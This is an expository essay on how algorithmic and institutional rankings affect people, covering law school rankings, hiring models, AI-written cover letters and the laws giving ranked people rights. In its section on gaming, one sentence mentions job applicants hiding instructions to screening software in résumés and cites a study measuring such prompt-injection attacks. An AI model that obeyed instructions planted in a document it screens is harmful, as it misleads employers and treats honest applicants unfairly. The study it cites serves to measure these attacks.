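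In the simulation, employers who all used one randomly chosen model made the worst hires of any group using language models, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. But employers made the best hires when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models agreed with one another more than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the lost variety.

A shared ranking hurts the people it ranks low mainly by making extra applications less useful. When employers' rankings were random and independent, a person who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as a person who sent one. When all the employers used the same model, the person was only about twice as likely. The smaller gap is fairer to people who have no time to send 30 applications. C would do better to look for employers with a different ranker, but job advertisements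 rarely say which one they use, and Erin Kistler's only clue was a web address.

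## How do people and institutions change their behaviour once they are ranked?

A person who sends 30 applications instead of one is reacting to being ranked. Sociologists call this *reactivity*, which means changing behaviour in response to being measured or ranked. The best-known study of it, Espeland and Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), examined how American law schools responded to the annual ranking in the magazine US News & World Report. Espeland and Sauder interviewed well over 100 administrators and faculty members, including deans.

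### How a ranking changed law schools

Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms. The first is the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, in which a ranking helps to make itself true. Suppose a law school drops seven places because of a trivial difference in its data. Some strong applicants now choose a higher-ranked school, so the next class has lower entrance-test scores, which count in the next ranking. Reputation surveys, which then made up 40% of the total score, could add to the fall, because academics, lawyers and judges were rating schools that many of them hardly knew, and some relied on earlier rankings. Universities also considered rank when deciding how much money to give their law schools.

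The second mechanism is *commensuration*, which means expressing different qualities in one common unit. One school may train lawyers for a poor rural area and another for large firms in New York. A single list reduces this difference to a higher and a lower rank, and schools get no credit for work the formula doesn't count.

Some schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, which left less for those who needed financial help. They printed expensive brochures for the people who filled in the ranking surveys, and their careers staff spent more time tracing graduates to ask whether they had jobs. Other schools improved their numbers while changing little else. They admitted students with low test scores to part-time programmes, which the formula left out at the time, or gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs.

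Interviews are good evidence of how administrators thought about the ranking, but weaker evidence of how much it changed what schools did. A dean who cuts a popular programme may blame the ranking for a decision made for other reasons. Cause and effect are also hard to separate when a school rises. Deese (2026) reports in *Texas A&M Law’s rise turns Fort Worth into unlikely legal education boomtown* that the law school climbed from 46th to 22nd in four years while it expanded its campus and attracted well-known faculty and donors. The money probably improved the school's rank, which probably helped it raise more.

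### When institutions supply their own data

Universities could easily change their numbers because they reported many of them themselves. Columbia University ranked second in 2022. *Class Action Alleges Columbia University Reported False Stats* recounts that Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, concluded in February 2022 that the university was misreporting its data. According to Stempel, a Reuters reporter, students later alleged that the false data included a claim that 83% of classes had fewer than 20 students. Columbia later put the share at 57%.

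Columbia sent no data for the next ranking, which placed it 18th, so the fall doesn't measure how much the wrong figures had helped. BestColleges' *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking* notes that colleges that don't submit data usually come out well below their reputation.

In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students (Reuters, *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit*, 2025). The students said Columbia's ranking had enticed them to enrol and let the university overcharge them. The settlement covers about 22,000 people, who would get about $273 each if all applied (TaxProf Blog, *Columbia settles class action lawsuit over its submission of incorrect data*, 2025). It pays nothing to the universities that Columbia pushed down the ranking.

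A similar case against the University of Southern California was due to go to trial on 8 December 2026. More than 2,000 former online students allege that its education school sent US News false data for years and used the resulting top-ten rank to sell degrees. Farrington (2026) reports in *USC Heads To Trial Over Claims It Faked Rankings* that a review the university commissioned found misreporting "from at least 2013 to 2021". The university denies that the students were harmed.

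An institution can also fall in a ranking because someone else controls its data. In September 2026, several of the highest-ranked high schools in western New York fell thousands of places in the US News ranking because the state had not allowed the use of their results in Advanced Placement exams, which test university-level material (Wooten, 2026, *Many Western New York high schools plunge in U.S. News rankings*).

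### The law schools' boycott

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which US News had always ranked first, announced that it would stop sending data. It objected that the formula penalised schools for supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based aid. Harvard's law school withdrew the same day. Dozens of other law schools and several medical schools followed.

US News continued to rank the law schools, using data the schools have to publish for their accreditor. But it cut the weight of the reputation surveys from 40% to 25% and gave full credit for long-term fellowships that schools fund for their own graduates. In the next ranking, Yale tied for first with Stanford. The 2023 ranking of universities dropped several factors, including class size, one of the figures in dispute at Columbia. Columbia had again refused to send data, and this time it came 12th.

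The boycott therefore gave schools some influence over the formula but did not let them leave the ranking. US News can also change the formula again. In September 2026 it added a factor called "earnings by major", and Princeton lost first place to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after 15 years, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking* (2026).

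Job applicants have much less power than the top law schools. They also supply data, such as a CV, but they don't know even roughly how the employer weights it, and they can't find the other applicants to organise a refusal. If C withheld the test mark, the employer would hire someone else. US News had a reason to negotiate because a law school ranking without Yale and Harvard would have looked absurd, but it would have had less reason to listen to a school in 120th place.

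Institutions can also present a rank in a favourable light. *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes* (Moody, 2026) describes many press releases celebrating the 2026 results, including some from colleges whose rank had fallen. Job applicants are less able to do this, because few employers will ever read an applicant's own account of a low score.

### Freelancers and a secret score

Like universities, freelancers on online labour platforms have public scores, but the freelancers may not know what goes into them. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) mainly examined how they cope. He studied one platform for over three years through interviews, archival records and his own observations as a registered user. The platform kept its scoring algorithm's criteria secret. Freelancers felt the algorithm's control over their work but couldn't adapt to it because they didn't know the criteria.

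Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their choice depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had fallen. Dependence presumably matters because freelancers with other clients can take fewer jobs there, while those without them have to keep guessing what will raise their scores.

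Freelancers can't reliably learn the formula by experimenting. If a freelancer takes shorter jobs for a month and their score rises, the cause could be the shorter jobs, a generous client or a change in the algorithm. Rahman calls this kind of control an "invisible cage" because freelancers can't predict what the platform will reward or when that will change. Secrecy may prevent some gaming, but it also keeps honest freelancers from learning what to improve.

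*Algorithms and their Affordances* (Bellesia, 2023) criticises research for dwelling on how little agency freelancers have. Other studies show freelancers finding ways to reduce their disadvantage, such as contacting fewer clients or undervaluing their work to avoid being penalised by the algorithm. These are real choices, but only the freelancers lose money by them.

### Why much of the effort cancels out

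When places are limited, one person can move up only if another moves down. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic ranking*, model what happens when everyone responds to this. Each applicant has some skill and chooses how much effort to make:

score = g(effort) × skill

benefit = chance of a place − cost of effort

The function g rises with effort, but each extra hour adds less to it and burdens the applicant more than the one before. Liu and colleagues prove that once everybody has made their best choice, each applicant's chance of a place is the same as if nobody had made an effort. More skilled applicants get more from the same effort, so a score that is worth the effort for one applicant is also worth it for anyone more skilled. The cutoff rises as everyone works, much as it did for C and D, and nobody can safely stop.

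A lottery can reduce this pressure. The school lowers the cutoff, then draws the winners at random from everyone above it. In one of the paper's examples, there are places for 20% of applicants, skill is evenly spread, the score grows with the square root of effort, and the cost is the square of effort. Applying the paper's formula to that example gives these results:

| Who enters the draw | Chance of a place | Share of the places' value spent on effort | Average score of those admitted | Average score of all applicants |
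|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% (no lottery) | 100% | 65% | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| Top 40% | 50% | 39% | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Top 60% | 33% | 21% | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Everyone | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Without a lottery, applicants spend effort worth about two-thirds of what the places are worth. The applicant at the cutoff gains nothing overall, because staying ahead of the next person takes effort worth as much as the place. A lottery among the top 40% cuts total effort by two-fifths. It also raises the average score of all applicants, because more people have a reason to try.

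This leaves the school worse off because the students it admits have lower scores. Liu and colleagues prove that a school using a single cutoff does best without a lottery. With several tiers, each giving a different chance of a place, some randomness can benefit the school too, for instance when a few applicants are far ahead of the rest.

In the six-applicant example, the employer could pick the two winners at random from A, B, C and D, whose scores run from 80 to 76. C would then have an even chance of a job and no reason to try for another mark. A would go from a certain job to an even chance of one, and might well object. The cutoff would move to the six-point gap between D and E, where a small error in the marks is less likely to change who qualifies for the draw. E could still benefit from catching up with D, but would gain only a chance of a job.

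The model also covers people whose circumstances make the same effort less productive. In this example, if a student at a poor school scores 20% lower for the same amount of study, matching an equally skilled rival takes 56% more effort and imposes 2.4 times the burden. Some disadvantaged students miss out on a place they would have got under equal conditions. Among students who can reach the cutoff from either background, more randomness narrows the gap in benefit between the two backgrounds.

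The figures probably overstate the waste, because the model assumes that applicants gain nothing from effort except a better chance of a place. Someone who learns chemistry to get into medical school still knows chemistry after a rejection. The assumption is more realistic when applicants put the effort into the application itself.

### When anyone can send a good letter

Tailoring a cover letter to a particular job used to take time, and people who suited the job found it easier or more worthwhile. Employers could therefore use the letter as a *signal* of ability they couldn't see directly. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where workers bid for short jobs. Before language models became common, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a coder's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids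 ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would complete the job. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted who would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any signal from letters. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers lost almost nothing because lower wages made up for weaker hires, so they may have little incentive to fix the problem. The simulation removes the whole signal and holds everything else constant, so it doesn't measure what happened in the real market.

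*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023 to write a tailored cover letter with one click. Only members who paid for a higher plan, from $8.95 a month, could use it. That plan also allowed 100 bids a month, compared with six for free members. Access to the tool seemed to raise a worker's chance of hearing back by about 5%, though this estimate was fragile.

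Across the market, the link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52%. It also weakened for letters written without the AI tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which. Good writers who never used AI therefore lost part of their advantage because other people used it. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation score, which summarises past work. The score is harder to fake, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage, as the use of past activity does on the freelance marketplace Malt. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall number of hires or in wages, although different people could have got the jobs without changing those totals.

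### Models that favour text like their own

Employers increasingly have a model read the letters too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools became common. Language models rewrote the summary at the top of each one, and each model then chose between its own version and the person's. After adjustment for differences in writing quality, GPT-4o chose its own version about 91% of the time. Several other large models had nearly as strong a preference for their own versions. They picked their own text even when human judges thought the person had written the better summary.

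In a simulated competition for interviews, candidates who used the employer's model to write their summaries were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The models date from 2024. The paired comparisons included only the summaries, so the effect might be smaller with full applications. Preferences between texts written by two different models were much less consistent.

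Telling GPT-4o to ignore who had written the text reduced its measured bias from 82% to 61%. Letting it vote with two much smaller models, which had little or no such bias, reduced the bias to 30%. But the two small models can outvote GPT-4o, and they may be worse at judging candidates. Xu and colleagues showed that voting reduced the bias, but not that it improved the shortlist.

If every applicant uses AI, the choice of tool can still matter. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score the results. Letters from two small models that run on a laptop scored lowest. When the scoring models were also given the CV, the differences were small, and letters from the most favoured models gained only about 0.12 points on a ten-point scale.

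Small differences can still change who gets through. Pagan and colleagues divided 50 candidates into a stronger and a weaker half by their CVs, then gave each half letters written by a different model. In the worst pairing, the choice of model pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more, even when everyone used the same model.

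Pagan and colleagues assume that people who can't pay use the laptop models. Many such people use free versions of commercial chatbots instead, so the disadvantage may be smaller than the study suggests. Letters mostly did better with the models if they were easy to read and stayed close to the wording of the advertisement. Applicants could write this way if they knew it helped, but they seldom know which model will read their letter, and they can't tell afterwards whether its style was the reason they didn't get an interview.

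*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* also found that polishing a résumé with AI was among the changes that most affected models' assessments, although the candidate's qualifications stayed the same. Some applicants go further and hide instructions to the screening software in their résumés, a practice examined in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026).

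### Is it improvement or gaming?

One way to judge a response to a ranking is to ask whether it would be worth making if nobody were ranked. Helping more law graduates find lasting work would still be worthwhile, but giving them temporary jobs to improve the school's figures would not, nor would hiding instructions in a résumé to influence screening software.

Many cases are less clear. Cover letters that applicants wrote themselves didn't make them better coders, but gave employers useful evidence of who coded well. An AI-written letter may read better but give employers less evidence. It can also remove an unfair disadvantage, for example for a good engineer who writes poor English and is applying for a job that requires little writing.

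Rules against gaming can also penalise real improvements. US News gave less credit for jobs that law schools funded themselves, which made sense when some schools used those jobs to inflate their employment rates. But the rule also counted against a school that paid a graduate to work for a legal aid charity, which Yale complained about, among other things.

People and institutions also differ in how freely they can respond to a ranking. Yale could risk a boycott because applicants would want to go there whatever US News printed. A freelancer who relies on one platform for rent can't take a month off in protest, and may hesitate to try anything that could lower the score. Paying for a better writing tool is cheaper and faster than learning a new skill, so applicants with little money or time may only be able to adapt by gaming the ranking.

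## Which legal rights do ranked people have, and do they work in practice?

Freelancers who can't afford to boycott a platform may still have legal rights against it. Laws in Europe and in some American states and cities now offer ranked people five kinds of protection: notice that software is involved, an explanation of the result, correction of wrong data, review by a person, and an outside audit. Employers have to give notice and arrange audits without being asked. People usually have to request explanations, corrections and reviews, and few will ask about a ranking they don't know exists.

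### Notice

The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires organisations to tell people when software alone makes decisions that seriously affect them, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Employers can often argue that their ranker falls outside this rule because a recruiter makes the final choice.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers software that only assists a decision. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes filtering job applications, deciding who gets into a school or university, and assessing for the police how likely somebody is to offend. Organisations that use such software will have to tell the people it affects that they are using it. This duty was to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved it to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*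 (2026). Most systems already on the market by then will stay exempt until their producers significantly change the design.

People who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo should get more detailed information, and get it earlier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires a platform to tell candidates before recruitment begins which automated systems it will use, which main factors those systems use and how much each factor matters. The freelancers in Rahman's study had to guess at this information.

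EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law. Until these countries pass a law, couriers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

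In the United States, whether employers must give notice depends on where the job is. Illinois has required notice since January 2026 but has not settled what it must contain. In May the state proposed requiring employers to name the product, its developer and the kinds of data it uses, then withdrew the proposal within three weeks, according to Epstein Becker Green (2026).

| Law | Whom the organisation must tell | Start |
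|---|---|---|
| GDPR | People about whom software alone makes a serious decision | May 2018 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Candidates, if the tool carries enough weight in the decision | July 2023 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Applicants and employees, when AI is used in hiring, dismissal and similar decisions | January 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers and candidates | December 2026, where countries have acted |
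| Colorado's SB 26-189 | People facing an important decision that software "materially" influences | January 2027 |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Applicants and employees who deal directly with the software | October 2027 |
| AI Act | People affected by high-risk systems | December 2027 |

Notice alone gives applicants few options. New York employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates can then ask for a different selection process, but the employer may refuse. Connecticut's notice could be more useful. Epstein Becker Green lists the software's trade name among the details employers should disclose, so Applicant C could look for an employer that uses a different ranker.

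### Explanation

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for their data and, if software alone made an important decision about them, for an explanation of the logic behind that decision. The organisation normally has a month to reply. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have considerably strengthened this right, although both concern credit scores.

The first, in December 2023, involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had turned somebody down after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the person the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court saw that this would leave people unable to get an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the software had produced the score and the agency, which did, wouldn't have to explain it. It ruled that producing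 a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that ranks applicants. An employer draws strongly on the score if its recruiter discards everyone who scores below 3 out of 5, but probably not if the recruiter reads every CV and only glances at the score. How much the right helps an applicant therefore depends on evidence that only the employer and the vendor have. It is also unclear whether the ruling protects people who never applied, such as the thousands in Jobindex's database whom the recommender leaves out of a recruiter's list.

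In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data was used in the assessment and how, in terms an ordinary person could follow. A complex formula would not be enough, but a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result.

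That kind of answer works well for a fixed credit threshold. A lender can say that an applicant with €500 less debt would have got the loan. But for C, it would describe only the old cutoff, which may have changed by the next round.

Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The Court accepted the objection in part but ruled out a blanket exemption. A company that wants to withhold information has to show it to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, so a regulator or court could use it to decide how much an employer may tell C about B. This is a sensible compromise, but a rejected applicant has to be willing to start a case.

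Article 86 of the AI Act will give people another right to an explanation. Someone harmed by an important decision based on a high-risk system's output will be able to ask the organisation that used the system what part it played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right will apply even if the software didn't make the decision alone, so it would cover many recruiters who work from a ranked list. The explanation may be less detailed than the one the Court required from Dun & Bradstreet, because an employer could describe the ranker's role without saying what would have changed the rank.

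The start date of Article 86 is open to argument. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay until December 2027 applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading it took effect in August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed part, so a company that received a request today could reply that no system counts as high-risk yet.

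The Platform Work Directive avoids much of this uncertainty. Workers can ask for an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must name a trained contact person who can discuss it. If the platform suspends an account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension starts, even if the worker doesn't ask for them. Courts can order platforms to disclose confidential evidence. But the rights to an explanation and a review don't cover people who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation, which could leave out some self-employed people who sell services directly to consumers.

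Colorado's new law also requires organisations to explain adverse decisions without being asked. The explanation must plainly describe the decision and the software's role, and include simple instructions for requesting more information, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Organisations have 30 days to provide this first explanation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). This should help people who missed or didn't understand an earlier notice on a careers page.

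### Correction

Under Article 16 of the GDPR, Europeans can demand that an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them. Coloradans will have a similar right from January 2027, and job applicants across the US would have one if the court accepts Kistler and Bhaumik's argument that a match score is a consumer report. In all three cases, people first have to obtain the data and find the mistake.

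The right of correction works best for plain facts, such as the job missing from C's record. An inference, such as a low estimate of how likely someone is to accept a job, is much harder to correct because there may be no document that proves it wrong. The EU's Court of Justice set a related limit on this right in 2017, in a case about an Irish trainee accountant who wanted to see an exam script. It ruled that exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, but that a candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers afterwards.

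A corrected record also helps only if somebody acts on it. Under the GDPR, an employer can take a month to respond, and two more if the request is complex, by which time another applicant may already be doing the job. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* pairs a right to correct factual errors with a right to "meaningful human review and reconsideration". Glenn Rodríguez, who found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment, needed something like that review as much as he needed the correction.

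### Human review

In the SCHUFA case, the Court treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban on important decisions made solely by software. The ban applies even if nobody complains. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly agrees. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can challenge the result.

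The largest penalty for breaking this rule came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers when it flagged possible fraud or their customer ratings were too low, and it permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. Uber also did not tell drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

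Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, a little under half of the legal maximum. The sum is large enough to matter to Uber, but the authority announced it four years after the conduct ended, and it does not repay the drivers' lost earnings. Rijo also points out that the GDPR does not forbid scoring or removing drivers. Uber might have lawfully removed the same people if an employee had reviewed and confirmed each case.

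The word "solely" therefore matters a great deal. When pupils in England objected to their calculated grades in August 2020, Ofqual maintained that there had been no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff had been involved. Courts have sometimes looked more closely at what the humans did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers for suspected fraud had been little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain those decisions.

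The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. The people who oversee the system must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the platform finds that a decision infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or pay compensation.

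Some evidence suggests that reviews are worth having because they can catch many of the software's mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Simet and Bacciarelli report that platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers, which works out to about 15 of every 100 surveyed. The workers reported this themselves, and nobody knows how many others would have been cleared if they had contested the decision.

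California's "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 947) applies the same idea to employers in general. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after vetoing an earlier version the year before. Employers can't rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) explains. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) gives managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files as examples. The worker also gets a written notice that describes the data and names someone to contact.

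The requirement for other information is promising because a manager who has to consult a colleague's evaluation, unlike the participants in Wilson's hiring experiment, could find something the software missed.

But SB 947 does not protect job applicants. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 also covered hiring and promotion, according to HR Dive. Applicants will have to rely on separate rules from California's privacy agency, which take effect in January 2027 and cover both hiring and dismissal. These rules require employers to give notice and, on request, information about how the software reached its result. But they apply only when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement, so an employer can avoid them by having a qualified person examine the output and other information before deciding.

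Even a careful review is harder to act on in a competition. A reviewer who concludes that Uber's software misjudged a driver can restore the account. But if the reviewer finds that C should have ranked above B, the options are to take the job away from B, find another job for C or apologise, and none of these laws specifies which to choose.

### Outside audit

New York City's Local Law 144 asks nothing of the applicant. An employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The auditor compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity with a simple figure:

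impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If an employer interviews 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the women's impact ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But interviewing one more woman would raise this ratio to 1, so ratios from such small samples are weak evidence.

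For a tool that only gives scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. This can hide a serious disparity in who gets selected. Suppose software ranks ten men and ten women. Men take the first four places, women the next five and a man the tenth, so half of each group scores above the median. If the employer interviews the top four, all of them are men.

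| What the auditor counts | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above the median | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.0 |
| Interviews | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The published ratio would be a perfect 1.0, although no woman got an interview. If the software had chosen the four, the auditor would have had to report 0. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0 and keep using the tool, subject to the ordinary laws against discrimination. The law also leaves out age and disability, two of the three grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

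For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city reads this to mean that the employer uses the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test and don't have to publish their reasons, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. The study's title refers to this ambiguity.

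Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with bad results also have a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, which would leave the applicants who most need the information least likely to get it.

The city has done little to find out. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Although these were not proven, the size of the gap suggests that the city barely checked.

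### Who complains, and who enforces the rules?

Nobody seems to keep a public count of how many people in Europe or the United States ask for explanations or reviews of rankings. The figures that exist are small. New York City, for example, received only two complaints about hiring tools in the two years the comptroller examined. Part of the reason was that calls to the city's helpline often failed to reach the right department, as most of the auditors' test calls did. Applicants who don't know that software ranked them also have no reason to call. The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

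People have done better when they act in groups. The Uber investigation began when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, which passed the case to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Like the English pupils in 2020, the drivers knew that something had happened to them and could find others with the same complaint. The Platform Work Directive makes group action easier by letting unions and other representatives bring cases for workers, and by requiring platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another.

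The American laws leave more to public officials. In Colorado, the attorney general enforces SB 26-189, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a problem that can be fixed. The bill gives individuals no new right to sue, according to an early summary by the Colorado General Assembly. California's SB 947, by contrast, lets workers sue and sets a penalty of $500 per violation, according to Epstein Becker Green's account of the bill before it was signed.

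Colorado also gave up a 2024 law that would have made companies assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, whether or not anyone complained. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. Before the law took effect, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which drops both duties (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law mainly provides for notice, explanation and review, which leaves more of the work to the person who was ranked. The lawsuit is still pending and could delay the new law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

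President Trump's 2025 order against disparate-impact cases had already moved federal policy the same way. A new Texas AI law requires proof that an employer intended to discriminate, according to Epstein Becker Green. Intent is very hard to prove when a model learned the bias from past hiring. California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, by contrast let officials consider whether a company tested its software for bias. A company that wants credit for its tests would presumably have to hand them over, which gives it less reason to keep them confidential as Workday did.

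People often have the fewest legal rights against the rankings that can harm them most. Nearly all the American laws in this section concern work, so Calvin Alexander could not use them to challenge his TIGER score. Even in Europe, the GDPR largely excludes police and criminal courts, which fall under a separate directive.

### Are the rules too expensive and too vague?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, Xinhua reports. Human review would probably be the largest cost. If all 36,838 applications for the web developer job led to a ten-minute review, the reviews would take about 6,100 hours, more than three years of one person's working time. If 1% did, they would take about 61 hours. The low number of complaints so far suggests that the second figure is more realistic, although easier procedures would presumably lead to more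 reviews.

The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill partly because it would have imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses that used "the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) says the rules in Illinois, New York and elsewhere are growing more complex. Depending on the law, a duty may apply when software "solely" makes a decision, when an employer relies on it "primarily", when it "materially" influences a decision or when it "substantially" assists one. An employer that uses the same ranking software in several states could have different duties to applicants in each.

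Vagueness can also help employers. In New York it lets them decide that a law doesn't cover them, and outsiders can't easily show otherwise. A simpler rule, such as requiring employers to give notice whenever software scores or sorts applicants, would be clearer for honest employers and harder for others to avoid. But it would also cover harmless uses, such as sorting applications by a required licence, which is the kind of overreach Newsom complained about.

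## How can researchers study what rankings do to the people ranked?

A notice or explanation helps ranked people only if they understand it and can act on it. Nobody can tell whether they can do both just by reading the law. Yuan and colleagues, who introduced the word "rankee", argued in a 2022 position paper that social scientists, human-computer interaction researchers and data scientists should study such questions together.

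### The 2022 position paper

The paper describes the people around a ranking as producers and consumers. Decision-makers can lack agency too, because some consumers act on a ranking without having any say in it. For example, a student who cares more about teaching than research can't change the weights in a published university ranking. Hiring managers have more power because they may choose the formula, but Yuan and colleagues doubt that managers can always judge the result. A manager who finds the top candidates good may wrongly assume that the ranker was also right about everyone further down.

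Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers combine field studies of how people use rankings with measurements of the rankers' risks and benefits, especially for ranked people who can't see how anyone uses their data. They also recommend that researchers make rankings explainable to the people affected, and they expect this to bring outcomes into line with higher ethical standards and new laws.

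This is a short call to action without new data. Yuan and colleagues ask who has agency but don't define the word, so nobody could use the paper to check whether a reform had given rankees more of it. The paper also moves between job applicants and universities, although their positions are very different. As Yuan and colleagues point out, universities can make educated guesses about which data affect their rank. Universities can also organise a boycott, as the law schools did, so researchers may learn little about someone like applicant C by studying deans.

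It is also doubtful that explanations lead to better outcomes by themselves. Knowing his TIGER rating did not help Calvin Alexander.

### What each discipline misses on its own

Social scientists can find out what people believe about a ranker and what they do in response, as Rahman did with freelancers. But interviews alone can't show which of the freelancers' theories about their secret scores were right.

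Human-computer interaction researchers can test whether people can use an explanation, though they often test it on the wrong people. *TRIVEA* (Yuan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual tool for exploring rankings whose formulas are secret. The tool builds proxy models of a published ranking, then charts which attributes seem to matter most around a given rank. In one scenario, an imaginary official wants to know why New Jersey fell from 34th to 46th in a ranking of American states' finances between 2006 and 2008. The tool points to a higher ratio of tax to income and a fall in the state's current assets.

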